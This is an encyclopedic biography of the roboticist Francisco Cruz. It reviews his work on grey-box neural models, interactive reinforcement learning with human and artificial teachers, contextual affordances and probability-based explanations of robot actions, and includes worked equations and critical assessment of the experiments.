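# Francisco Cruz: career and research in interactive and explainable robot learning

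## Training in Chile and the basics of robot learning

Francisco Javier Cruz Naranjo, who publishes as Francisco Cruz, is a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney. He trained in Chile and Germany. He studies robots that learn from a person's advice and can explain their actions to that person. Most of his work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward.

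Cruz came from robotics to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. His doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, 2017), examined whether a robot could learn faster with advice from a teacher and a model of what actions will do. Although this question concerned speed rather than safety, a person who can correct a robot during training has some influence over what it learns, and a person who understands the robot's reasons can better judge when to correct it. The link between his work and alignment became explicit later. The online bibliography *Francisco Cruz* lists papers on "human-aligned" explanations from 2021, on human-aligned reinforcement learning from 2023, and on adjusting an agent to people's differing preferences from 2024.

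### Posts and qualifications

The dates up to 2013 in the table come from the University of Hamburg's staff page, *Dr. Francisco Cruz*. Most of the later dates come from UNSW, and those for the posts at Deakin and the Universidad Central de Chile come from the bibliography.

| Years | Post or qualification | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Computer systems programmer | Diego Portales Institute, Rancagua |
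| 2002–2003 | Internship on a DAAD scholarship | RWTH Aachen University |
| 2004 | Bachelor's degree in engineering science | University of Santiago, Chile |
| 2006 | Engineering qualification and master's degree in informatics | University of Santiago, Chile |
| 2006–2013 | Research and teaching associate | Three universities in Santiago |
| From July 2013 | Research associate | University of Hamburg |
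| 2015 | Visiting researcher | Osaka University |
| 2017 | Doctorate | University of Hamburg |
| Since 2017 | Affiliated researcher | Universidad Central de Chile, Santiago |
| 2018 | Visiting researcher | University of Pernambuco, Brazil |
| 2019–2022 | Lecturer in emergent technologies and robotics | Deakin University, Australia |
| Since 2022 | Lecturer in cognitive robotics (present grade uncertain) | UNSW Sydney |

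His present grade at UNSW is unclear. The university's own profile gives only his starting post, Lecturer in Cognitive Robotics. ScholarLink's *Dr. Francisco Cruz Naranjo*, a page on a site that compiles academics' profiles, lists him as a Senior Lecturer, which would be an ordinary promotion after four years. Loop's *Francisco Cruz*, a profile on a researchers' network, uses the combined category "Lecturer / Senior Lecturer", so it doesn't show which is correct.

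### Grey-box models in Santiago

Cruz first qualified as a programmer in Rancagua, a city south of Santiago. Five years later he spent a year in the computer science department in Aachen on a scholarship from DAAD, the German academic exchange service. He completed his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Santiago, and from 2006 he did research and taught at that university, the Universidad Central and the Universidad Andrés Bello.

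His research in those years was on grey-box neural models, not robots. These models simulate industrial processes that engineers only partly understand, such as those in a fermentation tank or a chemical reactor. Engineers usually know some of the physics, like the balance of mass and energy, and can write it as differential equations, which form the "white box". But those equations include a quantity that is hard to derive or measure, often a rate of growth or reaction that changes over time. A neural network, the "black box", estimates that quantity from data, and the equations use the estimate to simulate the process.

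Gonzalo Acuña, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago and Cruz's co-author on all his early papers, gave a clear worked case with Erika Pinto. Acuña and Pinto (2006), in *Development of a Matlab Toolbox for the Design of Grey-Box Neural Models*, simulated a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. If x₁ is the degree to which the reaction is complete, its rate of change is

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.072 (1 − x₁) ρ

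where ρ is a factor that rises steeply with temperature. The equation is the white box. The network's job is to supply ρ at each moment, after which a computer can step the equation forward in time.

The network can be trained directly or indirectly. In direct training, the programmer compares the network's estimate of ρ with the true ρ and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This works in a simulation, where the true value is known, but that value is seldom available in a real plant. Indirect training needs only the final output, here x₁. The programmer compares the predicted x₁ with the measured x₁ and uses the equation to work out how the estimate of ρ should change. Over a short time step Δt, a small change in ρ changes the next x₁ by 0.072 (1 − x₁) Δt times as much, so the programmer can convert an error in x₁ into a correction for the network. Indirect training is weaker as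 the reaction nears completion, because 1 − x₁ approaches zero and the output then carries almost no information about ρ.

Acuña and Pinto built their toolbox on direct training, while Cruz worked on indirect training. In *Indirect training of grey-box models*, Cruz, Acuña and colleagues (2007) extended the network to include the equations, rewritten as discrete time steps, and used it to estimate one variable of a batch fermentation on a solid substrate. In *Indirect training with error backpropagation in gray-box neural model*, Cruz Naranjo and Acuña Leiva (2010) applied the method to a simulated stirred-tank reactor with 5% noise in the data. Both abstracts report success but give no error figure. *Propuesta Metodológica Para la Creación de Modelos Neuronales de Caja Gris* (Cruz, Acuña and Badillo, 2011) presents a procedure, based on this experience, for building such models in Matlab,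 a standard engineering program.

A grey-box model can predict its output well while getting the hidden quantity wrong, since different errors inside the model may cancel out. The earliest of these papers, *Identifiability of time varying parameters in a Grey-Box Neural Model* (Acuña, Cruz and Moreno, 2006), tested for this problem in a biotechnological process. It found that the data were enough to identify both the growth rate and the production rate, though the production rate was harder to identify because it depended on a single measured variable. Acuña and Pinto's reactor model also estimated the hidden quantity slightly less accurately than the output. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement and they accepted anything above 0.9, it scored 0.985 for the output one step ahead and 0.911 for ρ.

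Several researchers publish as F. Cruz, so attributing these early papers to him requires some care. ANID, Chile's research agency, lists the 2006, 2007 and 2010 papers on the same profile as the Hamburg doctorate. He published his first paper on reinforcement learning in 2014, after moving to Germany.

### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the program or robot that learns. At each moment it is in a state, which describes whatever matters for the task, such as where the robot's hand is and what it holds. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that is positive for a good result and negative for a bad one. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The designer must therefore include everything relevant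 in the state. If the state recorded the hand's position but not what it held, the command to pick up a cup would sometimes work and sometimes fail, and the agent would have no way to tell why.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule. Reward is the agent's only indication of the goal. If the rewards don't match what people want, a policy that earns more reward may give people worse results.

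An action that earns nothing now may make a large reward possible later, so the agent has to weigh future rewards against immediate ones. It does so with a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. The quantity it tries to maximise is

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts as 0.81. With γ at 0, the agent ignores everything beyond the next step.

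A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of this discounted sum if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the agent can choose well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. In the lecture slides *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, however, Cruz (2023) calls it "pointless" to offer Q-values to a non-expert as a reason for an action.

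While the estimates are still poor, always taking the best-looking action is a mistake, because the agent may settle on the first thing that worked and never find anything better. It has to explore. One common rule, ε-greedy, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. When it does explore, it is as likely to pick a terrible action as a nearly optimal one. The softmax rule is more discriminating. It chooses action a with probability

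P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and T, the "temperature", sets how adventurous the agent is. Take two actions with Q-values of 0.5 and 0. At T = 1 the agent chooses the better one about 62% of the time, and at T = 0.1 more than 99% of the time. Programmers usually lower T as training goes on. A suitable starting value depends on the size of the Q-values, which nobody knows in advance.

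### One step of SARSA

The Q-values have to come from experience, and SARSA is one method for extracting them. Its name spells out the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each step the agent applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the error: the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus what the agent had expected.

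Suppose a robot reaches for a sponge. The action earns no immediate reward, and its Q-value so far is 0. It leads to a state where the robot's next action has a Q-value of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the new value is

0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.135

The robot has received no reward, but it now rates reaching for the sponge as worthwhile because that action leads to a valuable state. If the next value stays at 0.5, a second visit raises the estimate to about 0.23 and a third to about 0.30. The estimate gradually approaches 0.45, coming within 5% of it on the ninth visit.

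SARSA learns from the action the agent will take next, even if that action is random. Q-learning, its best-known relative, uses the value of the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Cruz recounts a comparison by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. The Q-learning agent learned the short path along the edge, while the SARSA agent learned a longer path well away from it. An agent that sometimes moves at random near the edge will sometimes fall, and SARSA's estimates include those falls. The longer path is therefore safer for a robot that continues to explore while working in someone's kitchen.

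### Why a robot needs a teacher

The method is slow because each SARSA update passes value back by only one step. If all Q-values start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first success changes only the value of the last action. The next success can change the value of the action before it. A table-cleaning task in Cruz's thesis takes at least fifteen actions, so under those conditions the robot would need at least fifteen successes before its first action gained any value.

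The agent must also reach the goal in the first place. The task offers seven possible actions at each step, so an agent choosing at random would find a given fifteen-step solution about once in 4.7 trillion attempts. Longer solutions also exist, which improves the odds, but many wrong actions end the attempt. For example, a robot that wipes the table with a goblet instead of a sponge may shatter the goblet. A simulated agent can start again at once, but every attempt with a physical robot takes real time, and someone has to clean up anything it breaks.

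As a remedy, Cruz describes interactive reinforcement learning, which he went on to study. In this method, a person or another program that has already learned the task advises the agent during training. The agent still learns from its own rewards and continues on its own when the teacher gives no advice.

Advice can enter the loop at two points. In policy shaping, the teacher changes the action. For example, when the robot is about to drop the sponge, the teacher tells it to wipe the table instead, and it does. The SARSA formula stays the same, but the update now applies to wiping. In reward shaping, the robot carries out the action it chose, and the teacher then changes the reward. If a teacher had given the robot a reward of 1 for reaching for the sponge, the earlier update would have been 0.3 × (1 + 0.45) = 0.435 instead of 0.135.

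Policy shaping requires a teacher who knows the right action and can communicate it before the robot moves, perhaps by speech or gesture, which the robot must then interpret. Reward shaping only requires the teacher to judge a result and express that judgement as a single number. A bad instruction makes the robot waste a step or worse, but the robot still updates the Q-value using the environment's genuine reward for that step. A mistaken reward from the teacher affects the Q-value directly, and the robot cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

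People seem to be better at telling a learner what to do than at rating what it has done, which is called reward shaping, even though rating looks easier. In a human trial that Cruz co-authored, published in 2023 and catalogued by ARDC, the Australian research data body, people who gave instructions were more accurate, offered more advice per attempt and were willing to go on helping for longer than people who gave ratings.

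Cruz argues in his thesis that the teacher should intervene as rarely as possible, because an agent that is given the answer at every step is copying its teacher, including the teacher's errors, and is no longer doing reinforcement learning.

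## The Hamburg doctorate, 2013 to 2017: teaching robots with advice

In July 2013 Cruz joined Stefan Wermter's Knowledge Technology group at the University of Hamburg. His doctorate was part of TWIRL (Teaching With Interactive Reinforcement Learning), a project the group ran until June 2017 with CONICYT, then Chile's research funding agency. The University of Hamburg's *TWIRL* page lists Wermter as leading investigator and Cruz, Sven Magg and Cornelius Weber as associates. Magg and Weber co-wrote Cruz's first papers on robot learning. Two other members of the group, Johannes Twiefel and German Parisi, supplied the programs that recognised speech and gestures.

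Cruz spent part of 2015 at Osaka University's Emergent Robotics Laboratory, according to UNSW's *CSE welcomes Francisco Cruz Naranjo* (2022). Yukie Nagai, who worked there, later co-wrote his paper on what makes a good teacher. He defended his thesis on 10 July 2017, as Hummel (2017) reported on the group's website.

### The table-cleaning task

Nearly all of the thesis uses one simulated task. A robot using only its right arm faces a table divided into left and right halves. A goblet stands on one half, and a sponge lies at a separate place called home, where the arm starts. The robot must wipe both halves, moving the goblet out of the way to do so, and finish with its hand empty and the sponge back at home.

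Cruz describes each state by what the hand holds, where the hand and the goblet are, and which halves are clean. This gives 53 states in which the robot has finished the task or still can finish it. The seven actions are get, drop, go left, go right, go home, clean and abort, which restarts the task. The robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing and loses 0.01 for every other step, which discourages detours.

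The shortest solution takes fifteen actions. The robot wipes the empty half, puts the sponge back, moves the goblet across, fetches the sponge again and wipes the other half. This earns 1 − 14 × 0.01 = 0.86. If the robot moves the goblet first, it has to move it back later, so it needs at least twenty actions and earns at most 0.81.

Many actions lead to a failed state, which Cruz defines as a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. For example, the robot may reach for the goblet while holding the sponge, drop the sponge on the table, or wipe the half of the table where the goblet stands. After each failure, the robot loses 1 point and starts again.

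### Predicting which actions will fail

To keep the robot out of failed states, Cruz adapted an idea from the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object offers to a person or animal: a cup affords grasping and a sofa affords sitting. Roboticists had turned this into a relation between an object, an action and an effect, so that a robot could predict the effect from the other two:

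effect = f(object, action)

Cruz points out that this formula breaks down when the robot's own situation changes. A cup still affords grasping when both of a person's hands are full, but the person can't grasp it until they put something down. His contextual affordance therefore includes the agent's current state:

effect = f(state, object, action)

Earlier researchers had proposed "situated affordances", which allow for changes in an object's surroundings. Cruz's version allows for changes in the agent.

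A small neural network computes the function, with 20 inputs (13 for the state and 7 for the action), 30 hidden units and 13 outputs that describe the next state. All-zero outputs mean that the action leads to a failed state. Before each move, the agent discards the actions that the network predicts will fail and chooses among the rest by the ε-greedy rule, exploring 10% of the time.

Affordances made a large difference. Cruz trained agents with SARSA and averaged the results over 100 runs. Without affordances, none of the runs reached the goal in the first 400 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the agents succeeded about 35% of the time, and their average reward was still around −0.4. Constant exploration probably held them back, because an agent that acts at random on a tenth of its steps has only about a one in five chance of taking fifteen steps without a random action.

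With affordances, the agents succeeded in every attempt. They needed about 100 actions per attempt at first and close to the minimum after about 60 attempts, so Cruz plotted only the first 80. Their average reward rose from about zero to more than 0.8.

These figures make the method look better than it is. The success rate is perfect by design, because an agent that cannot enter a failed state continues until it finishes. The network had 371 training examples, exactly 53 states times 7 actions, so its training covered every case it would meet. The experiment therefore did not test whether it could predict the result of an unfamiliar action. The count of 80 attempts also excludes the ordinary trial and error needed earlier to collect those examples. Cruz acknowledges that a fair comparison has to allow for this prior information.

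### Advice from a robot that already knows the task

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback and Affordances* (2014), Cruz, Magg and colleagues combined affordances with a method other researchers had already used, in which one trained agent teaches another. The first robot learns alone and then tells the second which action to take at some steps, a form of policy shaping. A practical advantage of an artificial trainer over a person is that the experimenter can set exactly how often it gives advice (the probability of feedback) and how often that advice is correct (the consistency of feedback).

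Cruz first gave the learner a trainer that was always right, and kept the affordance network in place. Advice on 30% of steps was enough to reduce the number of actions, mainly in the early attempts. After 50 attempts, every group earned more than 0.8, including the one with no trainer, so the advice saved time but did not lead to a much better policy.

He then fixed the probability of feedback at 0.5 and made the trainer less reliable. When it erred, it recommended the worst action the affordance network allowed, which wasted steps but couldn't end the attempt. All of these learners still finished with less reward than the agent without a trainer. At a consistency of 0.9, the trainer was still imposing the worst available action on one step in twenty, long after the learner could have managed alone. In *Training Agents with Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*,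 Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2016) concluded that advice usually helps but that inconsistent advice can delay learning considerably.

People tire of giving advice, so Cruz also tested a trainer whose probability of feedback fell by 5% after each attempt. By the 25th attempt, it was giving about 28% as much advice as at the start. As the advice declined, the learners began to explore poor actions, so their performance dropped for a while before recovering.

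### Why the best performer may be a poor teacher

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2018), Cruz, Magg and colleagues tested whether the robot with the highest score is a good choice of trainer. They trained 100 agents for 3,000 attempts each, this time without affordances, and the agents developed different habits. Some nearly always took the short route ("specialist-A"), some nearly always took the long one ("specialist-B"), and others used both about equally ("polymath"). The researchers picked one agent of each type to study.

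| Agent | Average reward per attempt | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist-A | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Specialist-B | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

Cruz and his co-authors attribute specialist-A's higher score to its shorter route. But a perfect run on the short route earns only 0.05 more than one on the long route, so most of the 0.289 gap between the specialists probably comes from failed attempts. A longer route gives a randomly exploring agent more chances to fail.

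Specialist-A and the polymath then each advised 100 learners on a quarter of their steps. Learners with specialist-A did slightly better than agents without a trainer, but most of this advantage had disappeared after 400 attempts. Learners with the polymath improved faster and reached a higher reward.

The reason is that a specialist rarely sees some states. Every Q-value starts as a random number between 0 and 1 and changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. Specialist-A never visited some states on the long route, so its Q-values there were still random, and its "best" action was a guess. This did not hurt its own score, since it seldom went there. But a beginner explores widely and most needs advice in the states where the specialist has no useful advice to give. The polymath scored lower but had learned something about nearly every state.

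Cruz and colleagues therefore propose choosing the trainer whose visits are spread most evenly, as measured by the standard deviation. Their explanation is convincing, but they offer little evidence for the rule, because they compared one polymath with one specialist on a task that has two routes. They suggest that the same may hold for people, since a good soccer player is not necessarily a good trainer, but say they know of no study that confirms it.

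### How much bad advice a learner can take

Without the affordance network, wrong advice could end an attempt, and small changes in how often the trainer was right had a large effect. With advice on a quarter of steps, Cruz and colleagues found that a trainer who was right 80% of the time was about as useful as no trainer. With one who was right 95% of the time, the learner did about as well as with a perfect trainer.

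A short calculation makes this less surprising. If the trainer gives advice on 25% of steps with 80% consistency, the learner gets wrong advice on 5% of its steps. Over a fifteen-step attempt, the chance of at least one wrong instruction is about 54%. At 95% consistency, it falls to about 17%. More frequent advice doesn't solve the problem, because it also brings more errors. At 75% consistency, reward fell slightly as the trainer gave more advice.

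Cruz and his co-authors also varied the learner's obedience, the probability that it follows advice. With a perfect trainer, a learner that obeyed only a quarter of the time still did much better than one learning alone. With an unreliable trainer, low obedience was an advantage, but a crude defence, since the learner ignores good and bad advice at the same rate. Cruz suggested varying obedience so that a robot would follow its teacher's advice at first and later rely more on its own experience.

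The timing of advice matters as well. *Agent-advising Approaches in an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Cruz, Wueppen and colleagues, 2017) compared four strategies on the cleaning task. A trainer could give advice at random moments, early in training, only in important states where a wrong choice does the most harm, or only when the learner was about to make a mistake. Correcting mistakes led to the most reward and the fastest learning. It wastes no advice on a learner that is already right, but the trainer has to know what the learner is about to do. A program can look that up, while a person could know it only if the robot announced its next move.

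### Speech and gestures

Real teachers talk and point, and a robot may misunderstand them. For the speech experiments, which he first published in 2015, Cruz used Twiefel's recogniser. It took the ten best guesses from Google's voice search, converted them to sequences of sounds and picked the closest match among 33 permitted sentences. Cruz tested it with five microphones. With the best one, the recogniser made no errors at the microphone's normal position and got one sentence in 33 wrong from a metre away. With the worst, it got 27% of sentences wrong at the normal position and 30% from a metre.

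Cruz then trained a simulated Baxter robot with each of these two microphones at a distance of one metre. The trainer gave advice with a probability of 0.2 and a consistency of 0.9, so correct instructions reached the robot on about 17.5% of steps with the good microphone and 12.5% with the bad one. The robot learned faster with either microphone than without advice, and the difference between the microphones was not significant.

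This does not necessarily contradict the finding that small errors do great damage, because the robot was less exposed to wrong advice in this experiment. In Cruz's algorithm for it, an inconsistent trainer stays silent instead of giving wrong advice. Only the speech recogniser could introduce a wrong instruction, and the affordance network blocked any that would have led to a failed state.

The last experiments added gestures, which Parisi's program read from a depth camera. Each recogniser produced a label, such as "go left", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot took the label with the higher confidence and computed a combined confidence:

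combined confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

Here φ is the sum of the two confidences if the labels agree and their difference if they don't. Suppose speech has a confidence of 0.8 and the gesture 0.6. If both mean "go left", the combined confidence is about 0.80. If they conflict, it drops to about 0.17. This is below 0.25, the minimum that Cruz found worked best, so the robot ignores the advice.

Over 500 attempts, learners that received both speech and gestures gained reward faster, and ended with more of it, than learners that received either alone. High confidence means that the robot probably understood the teacher but, as Cruz notes, it does not indicate whether the advice was right.

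He then made the affordance network available only part of the time. At 30% availability, a robot learning alone did about as well as one with a teacher but no affordances, and at 50% it did better. At 100%, robots with and without a teacher both quickly reached nearly the same maximum. In this task, knowing which actions would fail helped more than having a teacher, although the network had the advantage of having been trained on every case beforehand.

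### What this leaves open about human teachers

No person taught a robot live in any of these experiments. In the speech study, a program with knowledge of the task chose the advice and played recordings of a human voice. In the gesture study, Cruz recorded each instruction four times and reused the recordings. This let him repeat a trial hundreds of times under the same conditions, which would exhaust a volunteer, but it also removed most of the difficulties of human teaching.

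The artificial trainer made independent errors, so after a bad instruction the robot usually got a good one the next time it reached the same point in the task. A person who misunderstands the task may give the same wrong instruction every time, which would leave the robot little chance to discover the right action. People also change how they teach as they watch the learner. Cruz called for live experiments with a wider range of teachers, and he later worked on one with Bignold, Vamplew and colleagues, reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

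The small size of the task is another limit. With 53 states, a network can memorise every outcome and a polymath can visit every state during training. A robot in a real kitchen faces continuous positions and objects it has never seen. Cruz expected his results to carry over to continuous tasks but did not test this.

More recent research has focused more on what the teacher believes about the robot. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examined 20 studies in which people taught robots, comparing when each robot updated what it had learned with when its teacher could see a change. In some studies the robot was not learning, but its scripted gaze and prompt reactions persuaded people that it was. These teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for a robot that could not benefit. When a robot learned only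 once, after the session, teachers gave less varied demonstrations because they couldn't see what it still lacked. Dallas, Dallas and Louie drew the 20 studies from a single reference list and do not present them as a systematic review, so the findings identify a problem without showing how common it is.

People could misunderstand Cruz's robots in the opposite way. The robots are at the most responsive end of Dallas and colleagues' scale because SARSA updates a Q-value after every action, but a single update may be too small to change what the robot does next. A teacher could therefore give good advice several times and see no result. The robot might also ignore an instruction for any of three reasons, which the teacher would be unable to tell apart: it had low confidence that it had recognised the words, the affordance network predicted failure or, in the obedience experiments, it ignored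 the advice by chance.

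## Santiago and Deakin, 2017 to 2022: robots that explain their actions

After his doctorate, Cruz joined the Universidad Central de Chile as an affiliated researcher, visited the University of Pernambuco in 2018 and lectured at Deakin University from 2019 to 2022. His papers from 2020 and 2021 give a Deakin address and one from July 2022 gives a UNSW address, which fits these dates.

He kept his Chilean affiliation throughout. Universidad Central de Chile lists two projects he led, one on deep reinforcement learning with interactive feedback for robot control (May 2019 to May 2021) and one on "human-like explainable robotic systems" (June 2021 to June 2023).

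Two Australian computer scientists, Richard Dazeley at Deakin and Peter Vamplew at Federation University in Ballarat, co-wrote most of Cruz's work on explanation. Ithan Moreira, a student at the Universidad Central, co-wrote one of the main papers with them. Angel Ayala and Bruno Fernandes, a computer scientist at Pernambuco, were regular co-authors on other subjects. UNSW's *Select Publications* lists their papers with Cruz on fire recognition and robot simulators. It also shows that he returned to grey-box models in 2020 to study how the brain regulates its blood flow.

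### Why a Q-value is a poor explanation

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew introduced their approach in 2019 with an agent that crosses a grid of twelve squares. In the first square, the action "down" had a Q-value of −0.181, the highest of the four. Giving this number as the reason would be accurate, but a layperson doesn't know the scale, and a negative number sounds like a reason not to go down. Cruz proposed that the agent instead say "I chose to go down because that has a 73.6% probability" of reaching the goal.

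The robot can also use these figures to explain why it did not take another action. Going right had a 65.6% probability of success, while going left had none. Cruz calls such explanations goal-driven because they relate an action to what the robot is trying to achieve. Most earlier methods were state-based, showing, for example, which part of a camera image had influenced the choice.

### Three ways to estimate the probability of success

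Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compared three methods. The memory-based method counts successes. The robot keeps a list of the states and actions in each attempt and, if the attempt reaches the goal, credits every entry on the list:

P = Tₛ / Tₜ

Here Tₜ is the number of times the robot has taken an action in a given state, and Tₛ is the number of those times that led to success. If the robot has gone left from a room 50 times and reached the goal after 40 of them, the estimate is 80%. The counts cover all of training, so early mistakes lower the estimate long after the robot has stopped making them.

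The researchers give the algorithm's memory use as O(s × a × l × n), so it grows with the number of states and actions, the average length of an attempt and the number of attempts. This looks too high, because the algorithm empties the list before each attempt and otherwise keeps only tables of counts. A more serious limit is that the robot must recognise states it has already visited, which is impractical with raw camera images.

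The learning-based method keeps a second table beside the Q-values and updates it in nearly the same way as SARSA:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The success flag φ is 1 when an action completes the task and 0 otherwise. It replaces the reward, with no discount factor, so a certain success counts as 1 however far away it is. Since the flag is separate from the reward, a designer can add hints to the reward without distorting the explanation. The method needs O(s × a) extra memory for one more table. For camera images, it needs a second neural network.

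The introspection-based method needs no extra memory, or O(1), because it converts the Q-value itself. If the only reward, R, comes at the end and lies n actions away, the Q-value is roughly R × γⁿ. The robot can therefore work backwards from the Q-value to the distance:

n ≈ log_γ (Q / R)

Cruz and his co-authors then turned the distance into a percentage:

P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀ (Q / R) + 1)

Here, σ is the amount of randomness in the robot's moves. The method sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The researchers chose the constants ½ and 1 to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods, and did not derive them from probability theory.

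With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 1 and no randomness, a goal 3 actions away has a Q-value of 0.729, which gives an estimated probability of success of about 93%. A goal 10 actions away has a Q-value of 0.349, which gives about 77%. Each further action lowers the estimate by 2.3 percentage points, so it reaches zero at 44 actions, even for a robot that never fails.

### Six rooms and a sorting arm

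In the first test, a simulated robot had to cross a floor of six rooms to reach a table. There were two routes of equal length, and each of the four middle rooms had an exit that ended the attempt. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor. The researchers trained 20 robots for 300 attempts each, first with reliable moves and then with 10% randomness.

All three estimates rose during training and ended at similar levels, close to 90% for the learning-based method when moves were reliable. They correlated closely with one another, though less so when moves were random. As a control, the researchers added noise to the memory-based figures, and the noisy figures correlated much less closely. The next table gives the mean squared error against the memory-based figures, as a range over the three actions available in the first room.

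| Estimate | Reliable moves | 10% randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-based | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 |
| Introspection-based | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 |
| Memory-based with added noise | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 |

The introspection-based estimate typically differed from the count by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the learning-based estimate by 10 to 13. The researchers had shaped the introspection formula to fit, which makes its smaller error less impressive.

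The explanations could also mislead people early in training. After 50 attempts with reliable moves, the memory-based estimate of the chance of success was 70% for going right and 48% for going left, although the routes were equally good. In the experiment with randomness, the estimates were 69% for left and 51% for right. The researchers attributed these differences to which route the robots had happened to explore first. A person who heard "right has the biggest probability of success" could easily take it as a fact about the building.

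The second test used a robot arm that sorted six objects onto two tables, choosing its actions from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. The arm received a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a maximum of 3. The researchers used only the introspection-based method in this test. After 300 attempts, the arm could explain that it first grabbed an object because doing so had a 59% chance of success, compared with 38% for moving left.

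Cruz and his co-authors did not compare these percentages with how often the arm completed the task. The formula also assumes a single reward at the end, but the arm received rewards along the way. If a flawless arm sorted one object every three actions, its first Q-value would be about 1.12, and the formula would give it a 79% chance of success instead of 100%.

### Chance and distance

The introspection-based method therefore measures the robot's distance to the goal more directly than its chance of getting there. In the six rooms, a greater distance also means a lower chance of success, because each extra move through a middle room is another opportunity to take the exit by mistake. Training strengthens this link, since the robot fails less often and wastes fewer moves as it learns. Two curves that rise for these reasons will correlate even if they measure different things.

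Once the robot is competent, its actual chance of success diverges from the estimate based on its Q-value. Under the softmax rule at the temperature used here, a robot that values the correct door at 1 and the exit at −1 will take the exit less than once in 2,900 moves. It will almost always reach the table, but a Q-value of 0.621 for its first move still gives an estimate of only 89.7%.

In other tasks the formula could rate a risky action as safer than a safe one. If an action has a 60% chance of winning the full reward at once and otherwise ends the attempt with nothing, its Q-value is 0.6, which the formula converts to an 89% chance of success. A completely safe route with the goal 10 actions away gets only 77%, because discounting lowers the value of later rewards. The robot would therefore choose the gamble and describe it as the safer option.

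The formula can't show this kind of preference, because a higher Q-value never gives a lower percentage. The learning-based table could show it, since its estimates would approach 60% for the gamble and 100% for the safe route. That difference is probably worth the extra memory for someone deciding whether to overrule a robot.

Later papers nevertheless used introspection for harder tasks. In 2021, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues applied it to a task with no fixed end. In 2022, Niclas Schroeter applied it to a simulated drone with Cruz and Cruz's former supervisor, Wermter.

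### What non-experts thought of the explanations

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on people in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*. They recruited 228 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 183 after excluding those who finished in under five minutes.

Each participant saw eight robot actions, two in each of four settings: a grid, the six rooms, the sorting arm and a real Nao humanoid in a copy of the rooms. After each action, the participant received an explanation based on either the Q-value or the probability of success, chosen at random, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. The researchers compared participants who rated their own machine learning expertise at 0 to 2 with those who rated it at 8 to 10.

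| Group | Q-value explanation | Probability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts also preferred explanations that compared the chosen action with an alternative. Among explanations that used probabilities, those with a comparison averaged 7.88 and those with a single figure averaged 7.25. Experts slightly preferred the single figure.

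The significance tests compared each set of scores with the midpoint of 5, not the two kinds of explanation with each other. The gap for non-experts is so wide that this hardly matters, but the smaller differences are less certain. The Q-value explanation was also a weak comparison, because almost any intelligible reason would score higher than "because it has a Q-value of −0.411". A harder test would have included a plain statement of distance, such as "the table is about three moves away", which would have been just as clear and closer to what the introspection formula measures.

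Participants had no way to check the percentages, and some were probably wrong. One explanation gave 95.8% for a Q-value of 0.744, but the formula gives 93.6%. Another, for the sorting arm, gave 55.1% for a Q-value of 0.237, but the formula gives about 45% with a total reward of 3. The high ratings therefore show that people found the explanations useful, not that the explanations were accurate. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure trust, and they planned to test comprehension later.

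### Bignold's studies of human advice

The same group studied communication in the other direction, from people to a learning agent. Adam Bignold, of Federation University, led this work, and he and Cruz contributed equally to the papers. One paper, *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), uses the term "assisted reinforcement learning" for the many ways of helping an agent with outside information.

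Their human trial compared ratings of the agent's last action (evaluative advice) with recommendations for its next one (informative advice). Twenty students with no machine learning experience took part, ten giving each kind of advice. They helped an agent with Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. At each step, they had half a second to press a key, for yes or no in the evaluative group and for left or right in the informative group.

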